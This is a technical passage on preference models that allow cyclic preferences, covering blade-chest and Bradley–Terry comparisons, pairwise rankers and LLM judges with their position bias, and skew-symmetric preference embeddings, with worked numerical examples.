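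### Accuracy against Bradley–Terry

Chen and Joachims tested the model on video games, tennis and peer grading. Makhijani and Ugander summarise the results by saying that the model performs well when the vector dimension d is large, roughly in proportion to the number of competitors, but improves only modestly on Bradley–Terry when d is small. This is discouraging because a large d gives up most of the reduction in parameters that vectors were supposed to provide.

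Duan and colleagues ran both models on five datasets, along with a generalised model of their own. They used three-fold cross-validation and measured the percentage of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly:

| Dataset | Bradley–Terry | Blade-chest | Reported spread of blade-chest | Generalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, small set | 65.49% | 65.51% | ±0.38 | 65.51% |
| Sushi, large set | 65.82% | 65.91% | ±0.51 | 65.93% |
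| Jester (jokes) | 62.36% | 62.42% | ±0.35 | 62.43% |
| Election | 65.31% | 65.33% | ±0.43 | 65.35% |
| Street Fighter IV characters | 53.29% | 53.29% | ±0.62 | 53.55% |

The largest gain for blade-chest is 0.09 percentage points, well within the spread. It shows no gain on Street Fighter IV, where almost a quarter of the triples looked cyclic. This fits the suspicion that most of those cycles were noise, since a chance cycle in the training data does not help predict the next game.

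On the small sushi set, the raw winning percentage of each pair scored 65.49%, the same as Bradley–Terry. With about 2,200 records per pair, the raw percentages already show which item the majority prefers in nearly every pair, so a richer model can hardly do better.

A real improvement can barely change accuracy, though. Duan and colleagues construct an example with eight pairs of players in which a transitive model predicts the wrong majority winner for two pairs. Its accuracy is 64.6%, against 66.7% for a model that gets all eight right. The difference is small because the two pairs account for only six of the 96 games, but someone who cares about those pairs would still want the second model.

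Lee and Chen found a much larger gain with their convex model, which can represent everything an inner-product blade-chest model can if the cap is loose enough. On professional StarCraft II matches among 1,958 players, it predicted 76.6% of the test results, against 71.3% for Bradley–Terry, and its test log-likelihood was also better. On men's professional tennis, with 723 players, it did slightly worse than Bradley–Terry on both measures, with 65.2% accuracy against 65.8%.

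Their explanation is that StarCraft players choose among many combat units with different strengths, while tennis players have fewer options and can't succeed professionally with an obvious weakness. This is plausible, but the 5.3 points don't directly measure cycles. The best-fitting model violates strong transitivity in 70% of StarCraft triples, but ordinary rankings can also violate that condition when their scores are not additive. Neither model accounts for time. If a player improved over the years, flexible pair scores could partly capture when two opponents met, which a single fixed strength can't do.

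Gu and colleagues tested the models on simulated data with known cycles. They generated results for 100 players from random blade and chest vectors, then trained models on 500 to 2,000 comparisons. Blade-chest predicted new comparisons better than Bradley–Terry. Because 100 players form 4,950 pairs, most pairs never met in training, so the learned vectors must have generalised from one opponent to another. The test strongly favoured blade-chest, however, because a blade-chest formula generated the data.

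### Other rating models that allow cycles

Causeur and Husson proposed a two-dimensional extension of Bradley–Terry in 2005. It places each competitor at a point in a plane and uses the distance between two points as the size of the pair score. The sign comes from the recorded games, and the competitor that won most of them gets the positive score. Three points 0.69 apart can therefore represent the three-group cycle.

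This geometry cannot represent some transitive data. In the earlier example with majorities of 60%, 60% and 95%, the distances would have to be 0.41, 0.41 and 2.94, but no triangle has sides of those lengths. The model also cannot determine the sign for a pair that has never met.

Multidimensional Elo, from *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, is much closer to blade-chest. It keeps the ordinary Elo rating as the strength and adds a short vector for the cyclic part, which enters the score through the same kind of formula as in the inner-product version of blade-chest. Unlike blade-chest, it updates the ratings after every game, as ordinary Elo does, which suits a league where results keep arriving.

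The majority-vote model of Makhijani and Ugander replaces the single formula for the log-odds with a vote over attributes. Each competitor has the same odd number of attributes, which are compared one by one with random noise, and whoever wins the most comparisons wins the contest. For example, three competitors could have the attributes A = (3, 2, 1), B = (2, 1, 3) and C = (1, 3, 2). Without noise, A beats B on the first two attributes, B beats C on the first and third, and C beats A on the last two. With logistic noise, each of these three results has a probability of 58%, which rises to 99% if all the attributes are five times as large.

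Makhijani and Ugander prove that three attributes are enough to match any probabilities on a single triple and to represent long cycles with arbitrarily large majorities. The model has a natural interpretation for human judgments, because a judge might well choose the response that is better on two of three criteria. Their concavity theorem also applies to this model, so it is no easier to fit.

Makhijani and Ugander also mention a cycle among four dice. The first die has four faces showing 4 and two showing 0, and the second has a 3 on every face. The third has two 6s and four 2s, and the fourth has three 5s and three 1s. Each die beats the one after it with probability 2/3, and the last beats the first. Every die has a single average value, but the spread around that average differs from die to die. Scores with unequal noise can therefore produce cycles, though Makhijani and Ugander note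 that the strength of such cycles is limited.

Duan and colleagues' generalised model replaces the fixed blade-chest pattern with one learned from the data. Each competitor has a single vector, and a learned skew-symmetric matrix determines how the coordinates of two competitors interact. A second matrix turns each vector into a strength. Duan and colleagues present the model as more expressive than blade-chest, which is true only of blade-chest without strengths. A change of coordinates turns any skew-symmetric matrix into the fixed pattern, and a free strength per competitor can match any strength the second matrix produces. The gains over blade-chest in the table above are correspondingly small, at most 0.26 points.

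Gu and colleagues replace the blade-chest formula with a neural network. The network takes the identities of two players in both orders, and the pair score is the difference between the two outputs. If the network is a single linear layer, this difference reduces to one number per player, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so representing cycles requires nonlinear layers. They report that on real datasets, using neural versions improved accuracy more than switching between blade-chest formulas did, and that their network was only slightly more accurate than a neural blade-chest model.

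Spearing and colleagues' baseball model adds a correction to each pair's Bradley–Terry log-odds instead of using vectors. Pairs can share corrections, and the model estimates the number of different corrections and skill levels. Rock-paper-scissors needs one skill level and one size of correction. Plain Bradley–Terry is the case with no corrections and a separate skill for each team.

The baseball model outperformed both Bradley–Terry and the earlier intransitive models on held-out games in all nine American League seasons. The league suits the model because every pair of teams plays often. If two teams have never met, there is no evidence about which correction the pair should get, whereas blade-chest can still draw some information from their results against other teams. The sampling algorithm must also explore many possible groupings, and Lee and Chen consider it impractical for large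 numbers of players.

### Responses that have no vectors yet

A fitted blade-chest model is a lookup table. Chen's program saves it as a file containing a blade vector, a chest vector and an optional strength for each player. The model cannot score a matchup involving a player who is not in the file, because that player has no vectors.

Researchers who use these models usually arrange their data to avoid testing on players absent from the training data. Lee and Chen remove test matches that involve such players. Duan and colleagues had two further datasets, of film ratings and Dota games, where the comparisons were too sparse for this. They reported no accuracy for either, and said that a model could only guess at random about unobserved players.

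This is the normal case for language models, because a policy in training keeps writing responses that no annotator has seen, and the developer needs a score for each of them immediately. The table is inefficient even for responses with votes, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt and each prompt has only a few. Eight responses form 28 pairs, but with d = 2 and strengths, the table would need 40 numbers to describe the scores of those pairs, and none of the numbers would help with the next prompt.

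Computing the vectors from a description of the competitor solves this problem. Chen and Joachims did this in a later version of the model, where a neural network turns a player's features into a blade and a chest, and the inner-product formula scores the matchup from both players' vectors. The features have to describe the player's properties, because a network that receives only an identity number, such as Gu and colleagues' network, has no information about a new player. For a response, the natural input is its text. A network that takes the text as input can produce a blade and a chest for a response that was not in its training data, and the two vectors together form a preference embedding.

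## Building a ranker that reads both responses

A joint ranker can also score responses that were not in its training data. It reads both responses together, so it compares them directly instead of first condensing each into a vector. To build one, a developer needs an input template, a way to turn the network's output into a probability, a loss, and a rule for ordering the two responses.

### From two texts to one probability

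The template marks where the prompt and each response begin. In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) put a special marker before each of the three texts. Their ranker, which later papers call PairRM, picks the best of several language models' answers. It uses DeBERTa, a 400-million-parameter network that processes text without generating any, to compute a vector at each marker. A small classification head combines the prompt's vector with the first response's vector and outputs a score, then does the same for the second response. The pair score is the difference between the two scores.

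This resembles Bradley–Terry, but each score depends on the prompt and both responses. A response can score 2 against one alternative and −1 against another, whereas its Bradley–Terry reward would be the same against both.

The other approach starts from a model that already writes text. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prompt a model to act as an expert rater of summaries and output 1 or 2. As the pair score, they use the logit of one token, the raw number the model gives that token before converting it to a probability. They choose the token arbitrarily, because training adjusts its logit to predict preferences.

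In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) label the responses A and B and fine-tune a language model to answer with one of the two letters. Their model, PairPM, computes the preference probability by dividing the probability of the letter A by the combined probability of both letters. If A gets 0.6, B gets 0.3 and other tokens get the remaining 0.1, the preference probability is 2/3 and the pair score is ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69.

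The loss is the same cross-entropy as for a scalar model, −ln of the probability the model gives to the response the annotator chose. In this example, it is 0.41 if the annotator chose A and 1.10 if the annotator chose B. Jiang, Ren and Lin print a formula with only the winner's term, which a network could minimise by giving every response a high score. They say they use the full binary cross-entropy, which also pushes the loser's score down.

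The order of the responses has to vary in training. If a dataset always lists the winner first, the ranker can reach almost zero loss by always choosing the first response. PairRM and PairPM therefore randomize the order of responses in each training pair.

Munos and colleagues compared a joint ranker with a scalar model of the same size, 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 comparisons of summaries. The joint ranker peaked at about 78% accuracy on test data and the scalar model at about 76%. Dong and colleagues made a similar comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used RewardBench, a benchmark in which each item pairs a good response with a worse one:

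| RewardBench category | Scalar model | Joint ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Chat Hard | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Reasoning | 86.4% | 94.7% |

Nearly all of the gain is in Reasoning (mathematics and code), where the error rate fell from 13.6% to 5.3%. The two models had the same training data but different learning rates and batch sizes, which may explain some of the smaller differences.

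### Representing cycles and comparing details

Joint rankers have two advantages over scalar models, one of which is that they can represent intransitive preferences. A joint ranker processes A with B, B with C, and C with A as three separate inputs, so the three pair scores don't have to sum to zero the way they do in a Bradley–Terry model. For any finite set of responses, a large enough network can produce any table of pair scores, without requiring a choice of vector dimension as a blade-chest model does.

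The ranker still has to learn the cycle from data. When a dataset has only two responses per prompt, evidence for a cycle has to come from different prompts. For example, annotators might prefer concise answers to detailed ones on some prompts, detailed to cautious on others, and cautious to concise on a third set. A joint ranker could combine these preferences into a cycle among three answers to a new prompt, if the same preferences hold for that prompt.

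The other advantage is that the network can compare details of the two texts. Suppose two solutions to a mathematics problem first differ at the fifth line. A scalar model judges each solution alone, so it has to capture the effect of that line in a single score. A joint ranker can use attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of the input, to compare the two versions of the line directly. This would help even if every judge agreed on one ranking.

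PairRM's results show this benefit without any cycles in the labels. In the main experiment, the training labels came from BARTScore, an automatic metric that gives each answer one number for its similarity to a reference answer, so the labels always form a ranking. When ChatGPT compared the candidates for each prompt, PairRM's choices ranked better on average (3.20) than those of two rankers that score each answer alone (3.50 and 3.66). Fitting cyclic labels cannot explain that lead, though the three rankers also differ in architecture and training.

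PairRM's advantage was also large on short texts. In Chinese-to-English translation, using PairRM to choose among candidates raised the standard quality score by 6.1%, while one of the single-response rankers raised it by 0.6%. Jiang, Ren and Lin suggest that short candidates are so similar that a ranker struggles to distinguish them when it scores each one separately. The gain in Dong and colleagues' Reasoning category could have a similar cause, since a wrong solution may differ from a right one in a single step.

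Munos and colleagues point out another benefit of a joint ranker. Its best prediction for a pair does not depend on how often other pairs appear in the data, whereas scalar rewards do depend on this when Bradley–Terry does not fit the data, cyclic or not. With limited data the ranker will still be less accurate on rare pairs, but a developer can keep it and add new comparisons when the policy starts writing different responses.

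A developer can measure how much the ranker gains from representing cycles and how much it gains from comparing the texts directly. The developer collects comparisons of at least three responses per prompt, computes the ranker's scores for every pair, and splits those scores into a ranking and a circulation (the cyclic part). The circulation's contribution is the drop in accuracy when the developer predicts held-out votes from the ranking alone instead of the full scores. If the ranking alone still beats a scalar model trained on the same data, the remaining lead probably comes from comparing the texts directly.

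### When the answer depends on the order

A joint ranker can prefer A to B when A comes first, then reverse its choice when the order is swapped, which no set of preferences could justify. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the design of language models. The network encodes the position of every token, and in most language models each token can draw only on earlier ones. Tokens in the second response can therefore use the first response, but not the reverse.

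Write f(A,B) for the log-odds that the ranker gives to the first response when A comes before B. Suppose it produces these outputs:

| Order of responses | Probability that the first is better | Log-odds for the first |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 80% | f(A,B) = 1.39 |
| B, then A | 60% | f(B,A) = 0.41 |

The ranker favours whichever response comes first. To repair the scores, run both orders and take half the difference:

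s(A,B) = ½ [f(A,B) − f(B,A)] = ½ (1.39 − 0.41) = 0.49

This gives A a 62% chance of being preferred. Swapping A and B in the formula flips the sign, giving ½ (0.41 − 1.39) = −0.49, so the repaired score is exactly skew-symmetric whatever the network outputs. Half the sum of the two original scores, 0.90, is the bonus for coming first. The repair does not remove cycles, because it doesn't constrain the sum of the scores around a triangle. It also leaves biases unrelated to order, such as a preference for longer answers.

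One can also average the probabilities. The ranker gives A 80% in the first order and 40% in the second, which averages to 60%. The two methods agree closely here but can differ a lot. Suppose the correct score for A is 2, which is a probability of 88%, and coming first adds 2 to a response's log-odds. The ranker then gives A 98% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. Taking half the difference between the two scores recovers 88%, but averaging the probabilities gives 74%.

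Averaging the probabilities from the two orders is safer than averaging the logits if the ranker is sometimes overconfident. Suppose it gives A a 99.99% chance of winning in one order and 10% in the other. Averaging A's logits gives 97%, because the extreme output dominates, while averaging the probabilities gives 55%.

Either repair needs two passes through the network for each pair. Scoring every pair among eight responses takes 56 passes, against eight for a scalar model. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that joint rankers can capture cycles but object that the number of passes grows quadratically with the number of responses. Dong and colleagues trained PairPM but still used their scalar model to rank responses during policy training, partly to avoid the extra passes. They also found it easier to subtract a length penalty from a single reward.

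Randomising the order of responses in training takes less compute but does not guarantee consistency. It stops position from predicting the label across the dataset, so a ranker that always favours one position will have a higher loss. But if each pair appears in only one order, nothing directly forces the two outputs for that pair to agree. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) adds a squared-error penalty when reversing the order changes the reward model's relative judgment, and a coefficient sets the balance between consistency and accuracy.

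After training with the two responses in random order, PairRM picked the same winner in both orders more than 90% of the time. Jiang, Ren and Lin do not report the rate without shuffling, so the figure does not show how much shuffling helped. Zhang and colleagues say that outputs remain highly asymmetric after this kind of training. Both claims can be true, because a ranker that scores response A at 80% in one order and 55% in the other still picks A both times.

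PairRM was most consistent when the candidates were far apart in quality, but Xu and colleagues found cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's judgments mostly among models of similar quality. If a developer scores each pair in only one order, position bias can therefore create false cycles among the responses where real ones are most likely.

### Judges that reason before choosing

Many recent joint rankers are generative judges, language models that write an analysis of both responses before stating which is better. This lets a judge check a calculation or a claim before choosing, but generating the analysis takes much more computation than reading a single logit. Developers often train these judges with reinforcement learning. The judge writes several analyses of the same pair, and training reinforces those that end in the correct verdict.

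A developer can estimate a preference probability by sampling the judge repeatedly and counting its verdicts. If six of eight favour A, the estimate is 75% and the pair score is 1.10. However, this share measures how consistent the judge is, not how many people would agree with it. If two thirds of annotators prefer A, the judge's reward is highest when it chooses A every time. It can then represent the direction of a cycle but not the size of the majorities, unless the developer calibrates its outputs against human votes.

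Reasoning does not remove order dependence. *J1* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge with a reward for reaching consistent verdicts, and tested it on two benchmarks in which one response is objectively correct:

| Result | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in one order | 58.4% | 52.3% |
| Correct in the other order | 58.2% | 64.6% |
| Correct in both orders | 43.9% | 45.4% |
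| Verdict changes with the order | 28.7% | 26.0% |

A judge that changes its verdict when the responses are swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders, so ordinary accuracy counts half of these cases as successes. On PPE Correctness, the J1 judge was right in both orders on 43.9% of pairs and changed its verdict on 28.7%. Adding half of the 28.7% to the 43.9% gives its average accuracy of about 58.3%. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) therefore reports accuracy in both orders as a separate, stricter measure. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. J1 kept the same verdict on 71.3% of pairs and was correct on 62% of those.

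*J1* also describes a version that scores each response alone, so its judgments cannot depend on order. It did better than the pairwise version on the stricter measure. But it is a scalar model and cannot represent cycles, so a developer who expects them has to keep the pairwise judge and deal with its order dependence.

Several projects have reduced the problem by training. *J4R* (2025) found that consistency falls as tasks get harder and is very poor on reasoning tasks. It treats the two orders as equivalent starting points in reinforcement learning, and reports that this improves both consistency and accuracy. *ConsistRM* (2026), which trains a judge on its own labels, raised the judge's consistency score by 5.3 points, versus 1.4 for a simpler training method. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), consistency rose steadily with the amount of training data, and the weaker of two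 starting models gained substantially.

Scoring each pair in both orders is a better check for position bias than averaging across pairs, which can hide it. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first response 60% of the time, while the paper's own judge initially favoured the second. Reinforcement learning brought that judge's share of first-response picks close to 50%, but a judge that always picked the first response on half the prompts and the second on the other half would also average 50%. The share also kept varying from batch to batch until the researchers added a correction for position.

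Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes a judge less sensitive to the order of the responses. Xu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did so for GPT-4-Turbo. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judging without reasoning always lowered the mean squared difference between the two orders, even where the mean absolute difference rose. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so reasoning seems to produce more extreme reversals. One likely explanation is that after writing reasoning that favors one response, a judge gives that response almost all the probability.

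Running both orders therefore remains common. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) has its judge choose a winner in each order and records a tie if the two verdicts disagree. This applies the half-difference repair to verdicts. If choosing the response shown first counts as +1 and choosing the second counts as −1, a judge that picks the first both times gets ½ (1 − 1) = 0. If the J1 judge followed this rule on PPE Correctness, 28.7% of the pairs would become ties.

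### Picking one response from the pair scores

A joint ranker produces a table of pair scores, but an application often has to return a single response. Jiang, Ren and Lin tested three rules for choosing it. One counts each response's wins, another adds up its pair scores, and the third runs a knockout tournament. For each pair, the summing rule adds the difference between the scores from the two orders, so it also corrects for the effect of presentation order.

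The earlier example of a cycle, with s(A,B) = 2, s(B,C) = 1 and s(C,A) = 0.6, shows how the first two rules differ:

| Response | Pair scores | Wins | Summed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 against B, −0.6 against C | 1 | 1.4 |
| B | −2.0 against A, 1.0 against C | 1 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.6 against A, −1.0 against B | 1 | −0.4 |

Counting wins gives a three-way tie. Summing the scores picks A, because its win over B is large and its loss to C is small. Each sum is three times the strength found by splitting the same scores into a ranking and a circulation, so summing follows the ranking and ignores the circulation. In a cycle with equal majorities, the sums also tie.

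In the knockout, two responses meet and the winner meets the next one, until every response has had a turn. The result for this cycle depends on the draw:

| First match | Winner | Second match | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The response left out of the first match always wins. If the draw is random, each response wins a third of the time, including B, which has the lowest summed score. Rerunning the knockout with a different draw can therefore reveal a cycle, provided the ranker's outputs stay the same. If two draws produce different winners and there are no ties, no response beats all the others.

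When there is a Condorcet winner, the knockout always finds it, because that response wins every match it plays. Counting wins also finds it, but summing scores may not. In the earlier transitive example with majorities of 55%, 55% and 95%, the summed scores are 0.40 for A and 2.74 for B, so summing wrongly picks B, as Bradley–Terry does.

The knockout also requires the least computation. With PairRM's 11 candidates, it needs ten matches, or 20 passes, while scoring every pair in both orders takes 110. But one wrong result in a knockout can eliminate the best response, whereas summing spreads the effect of each error over many comparisons.

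In a summarisation test, the three rules performed almost equally well. On ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, the knockout and the count of wins both scored 47.29, and summing the scores gave 47.39. Jiang, Ren and Lin made summing the default. PairRM learned from automatic quality metrics, each of which ranks the candidates, so its scores probably contained few cycles that could lead the rules to different choices.

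## Building a skew-symmetric preference embedding

A preference embedding model runs the network once per response to produce a vector, then computes all the pair scores from the vectors with a fixed formula. Eight responses therefore need eight passes, instead of the 56 that the joint ranker needs. Swapping two responses always flips the sign of their score because the formula is skew-symmetric. But the network never processes the two responses together, so it cannot directly compare the lines where they differ.

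Zhang and colleagues presented one such model, the General Preference Model, at ICML 2025. It combines a language model with the scoring formula of blade-chest models.

### From text to a pair score

A scalar reward model is usually a language model with a small addition at the end. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, a linear layer converts the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed by the last token, into a single reward. The General Preference Model replaces that last step with several:

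1. The language model reads the prompt and one response, and produces a final hidden state.
2. A linear layer called the embedding head converts the hidden state into 2k numbers, which form k blocks of two coordinates each.
3. The model divides this vector by its length, so that every embedding has length 1.
4. A second linear layer, the gate, reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and gives each block a weight.
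5. To compare responses A and B, the model computes a1·b2 − a2·b1 in each block, where a1 and a2 are A's two coordinates and b1 and b2 are B's. It multiplies each result by the block's weight and adds them up to get a raw score.
6. Dividing the raw score by a temperature of 0.1 gives the pair score, and the logistic function turns that into a preference probability.

The weights depend only on the prompt. Since later tokens do not affect earlier ones, the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same whichever response follows, and the gate needs no extra forward pass. Zhang and colleagues require only that the weights are not negative. In the code they released with a model based on Gemma 2B, *General Preference Representation Model (GPM)*, the weights of all the blocks also sum to 1, so a model with one block always gives it a weight of 1.

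The gate sets how much each difference between responses counts, depending on the prompt. Suppose the first block favours A by 0.3 and the second favours B by 0.2. With equal weights, the raw score is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so the pair score is 0.5 and A has a 62% chance of being preferred. If another prompt puts weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on the same blocks, the raw score is 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.10, and A's chance falls to 27%.

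The embedding head and gate add few parameters. If the hidden state has 2,048 numbers and the model has three blocks, the embedding head has 12,288 parameters and the gate has 6,144, compared with 2,048 for a scalar reward and billions for the language model itself.

Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as the other models. If several judges voted on a pair, the loss can use their vote share instead of a single winner. Each comparison changes weights that all responses share, so it also moves the embeddings of other responses, including ones no annotator has seen. In a blade-chest table, a comparison changes only the vectors of the two competitors.

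The model divides the raw score by a temperature because unit vectors, with weights that sum to 1, keep that score between −1 and 1. Without the division, the model could never give a response more than a 73% chance of being preferred, and its loss could not fall below 0.31 even on pairs where every judge agrees. Dividing by 0.1 raises the largest possible pair score to 10, or 99.995%. Spreading the weight over several blocks lowers this limit. With three equal weights, it is 3.33, or 96.6%. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.1 by testing on validation data.

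The formula appears with two opposite signs, so a developer has to check which version is in use. The paper's definition and released code use a1·b2 − a2·b1. Its implementation section multiplies the same matrix in a different order, which gives a2·b1 − a1·b2. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) also uses the second version. Either version works on its own, because swapping the two coordinates in every block converts one into the other, but training with one and scoring with the other would reverse every prediction.

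### Three responses on a circle

With a single block, every embedding is a point on a circle of radius 1. Place three responses 120° apart:

| Response | Angle | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.866) |

The raw score for A against B is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. The raw score for B against C is (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866. C beats A by the same amount. At a temperature of 1, each favoured response would win 70% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, the pair score is 0.866 / 0.1 = 8.66, and each favoured response would win 99.98% of the time.

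The raw score for two points on the circle is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first to the second. Each response therefore beats any response less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to any less than half a turn clockwise. If all the responses lie within half a circle, they form a ranking, with the best at the clockwise end. If they spread over more than half the circle, some form cycles.

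Huang and colleagues write that the model naturally represents cyclic structures when the embedding has more than two coordinates, but the embedding in the example has only two.

Because the temperature is low, small angles matter. Two responses 4° apart produce a two-thirds majority, 13° produces a 90% majority, and 27° produces a 99% majority.

### Blade-chest and Bradley–Terry as special cases

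With one block, the formula is the inner-product version of blade-chest without strengths. The first coordinate is the blade and the second is the chest:

a1·b2 − a2·b1 = blade(A)·chest(B) − blade(B)·chest(A)

The three points on the circle are the same three pairs of numbers that produced a cycle in the one-dimensional blade-chest example. A model with k blocks corresponds to a blade-chest model whose blades and chests have k numbers each. For any one prompt, the weights don't change this correspondence, because multiplying both coordinates of a block by the square root of its weight has the same effect as applying the weight. The embedding head computes its vectors from the text, whereas the blade-chest model looks them up in a table.

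The formula also includes Bradley–Terry as a special case. If each response has the vector (r, c), where r is its reward and c is a constant shared by all responses, the raw score for A against B is r(A)·c − c·r(B), which is c times the difference in rewards. When c equals the temperature, the pair score is exactly the Bradley–Terry score.

The formula always combines coordinates in the same pattern, but this does not restrict what the model can represent. Huang and colleagues write the model with a general skew-symmetric matrix, in which any two coordinates can interact. Zhang and colleagues prove that if such a matrix also preserves the length of every vector, an orthogonal change of coordinates, such as a rotation, turns it into the fixed pattern of separate blocks. The embedding head can learn that change itself. A general skew-symmetric matrix may stretch some directions more than others,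 and the block weights account for this difference.

### The same formula in decision theory

Decision theorists studied functions of this kind decades before anyone applied them to language models. In expected utility theory, a person gives each outcome a utility and prefers the lottery with the higher average. Every lottery then has one number, so preferences cannot be cyclic. Peter Fishburn replaced the utility of one lottery with a function φ(p,q) of two lotteries, which is positive when the person prefers p to q. Swapping the lotteries flips its sign, and it is linear in the probabilities of each:

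φ(p,q) = the sum over all outcomes i and j of p(i)·q(j)·φ(i,j)

Here p(i) is the probability of outcome i in lottery p. If φ(i,j) is a difference in utilities, u(i) − u(j), the sum is the difference in expected utility. Otherwise, preferences between lotteries can form a cycle. The axioms for these functions come from Fishburn (1981), *An axiomatic characterization of skew-symmetric bilinear functionals, with applications to utility theory*. *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* gives their usual short name, SSB functionals, where SSB stands for skew-symmetric and bilinear.

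*A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) extends the idea to choices whose outcome depends on an unknown state of the world. The model compares the outcomes of two choices in each state and averages the results. For example, the attributes from the majority-vote example, A = (3, 2, 1), B = (2, 1, 3) and C = (1, 3, 2), can be treated as payments in three equally likely states. If φ is +1 when the first payment is larger and −1 when it is smaller, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by an average of 1/3.

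All three choices offer the same payments with the same chances, so they have equal expected utility. If each state stands for one group of annotators and each payment for a place in that group's ranking, the example becomes the three-group cycle.

Umer and colleagues describe the General Preference Model as a version of this theory in which learned embeddings supply φ. A policy is a lottery over responses, and the formula is linear in each vector, so the average raw score between two policies equals the raw score between their average embeddings. A developer who samples 100 responses from each policy can therefore average each set of 100 vectors and compute one score instead of scoring 10,000 pairs. A policy that gives A, B and C on the circle equal probability has an average embedding of (0, 0), so its average score against every possible response is zero.

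A policy can have a positive average pair score, though, and still lose most comparisons. Suppose it writes one of two responses, the first a third of the time and the second two thirds of the time. If 99.9% of judges prefer the first to some alternative, but only 20% prefer the second to that alternative, the average pair score is 1.38 in the policy's favour, because the first response wins by such a large margin. Yet judges would choose the policy's response only 47% of the time.

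### What unit length rules out

Zhang and colleagues normalise the embeddings to keep training stable and the scores bounded. But the Bradley–Terry vectors (r, c) have different lengths when the rewards differ, so a model with one block and unit-length embeddings cannot use them. On the circle, the three scores in a ranking would have to satisfy sin x + sin y = sin(x + y), where x is the angle from A to B and y the angle from B to C. The left side exceeds the right by

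4 · sin(x/2) · sin(y/2) · sin((x + y)/2)

which is zero only if at least two of the responses share the same point. One normalised block therefore cannot exactly represent three different rewards.

The error is usually small at a temperature of 0.1. Suppose A beats B and B beats C with pair scores of 2 each. Bradley–Terry predicts a score of 4 for A against C, which is a 98.2% chance that A wins. The circle gives 3.92, or 98.1%. The gap in the scores widens for larger differences, but by then both models give the winner a probability of almost 100%.

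Cycles with mild majorities are fitted less accurately. If three unit vectors form a cycle, the angles between them add up to 360°. All three scores can be equal only when each angle is 120°, which gives each favoured response a 99.98% chance of winning. The scores can all be small if two of the angles are close to 180°, but then the third score is roughly the sum of the other two. When the true majorities are two thirds on every pair, the best fit that one normalised block can reach is about 61%, 61% and 72%. This fit favours the right response in every pair but makes one majority larger than the other two.

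A second block solves both problems by acting as padding. Its second coordinate is zero for every response, so the block adds nothing to any score, and its first coordinate is set to bring the total length to 1. The vectors in the first block can then be shorter than 1. With equal block weights, the two-thirds cycle can be represented by first-block vectors still 120° apart but shortened to 0.4, with a first padding coordinate of 0.917 for every response. Each raw score is 0.5 × 0.4² × 0.866 = 0.069, which makes the pair score 0.69 and the majority two thirds.

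Bradley–Terry comes back in the same way. For rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the vectors are:

| Response | Reward | First block | Padding block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (0.283, 0.707) | (0.648, 0) |
| B | 0 | (0, 0.707) | (0.707, 0) |
| C | −1 | (−0.283, 0.707) | (0.648, 0) |

The raw score for A against B is 0.5 × 0.283 × 0.707 = 0.1, so the pair score is 1. For A against C, the pair score is 2, as Bradley–Terry requires. With equal weights, this arrangement works for rewards up to 5 apart, and 5 is also the largest pair score the model can produce. If the gate moves most of the weight to the first block, the limit approaches 10.

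### How many coordinates a set of responses needs

Zhang and colleagues prove that, ignoring the length limit and the temperature, embeddings can reproduce any table of pair scores exactly. Their construction gives each response's vector one block for every response in the set. In A's vector, the block for another response X contains (½ s(A,X), 0), and A's own block contains (0, 1), with signs chosen to match the formula in step 5.

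Comparing A with B shows why this works. In B's block, A has (½ s(A,B), 0) and B has (0, 1), which contributes ½ s(A,B). In A's block, A has (0, 1) and B has (½ s(B,A), 0), which contributes −½ s(B,A), equal to ½ s(A,B) by skew-symmetry. All other blocks contribute zero because both second coordinates are zero, so the total is s(A,B).

For n responses this takes 2n coordinates, twice as many as necessary. A second construction handles two responses at a time. Choose any two responses A and B whose score is not zero, and call that score c. Give every response X, including A and B themselves, the block

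( s(A,X), s(B,X)/c )

A's block is then (0, −1) and B's is (c, 0). The formula gives A a score of 0 × s(B,X)/c + 1 × s(A,X) = s(A,X) against X, and gives B a score of c × s(B,X)/c = s(B,X). One block therefore reproduces every comparison that involves A or B.

Subtracting the block's scores from the table leaves a skew-symmetric table that is zero for every pair that includes A or B, so only the other n − 2 responses remain. Repeating this step with two of the remaining responses at a time eventually leaves a table of all zeros. Each block uses two coordinates and accounts for all the remaining scores of at least two responses. A single leftover response has no other response to be compared with, so it needs no block. A set of n responses therefore needs at most n coordinates, or n − 1 if n is odd.

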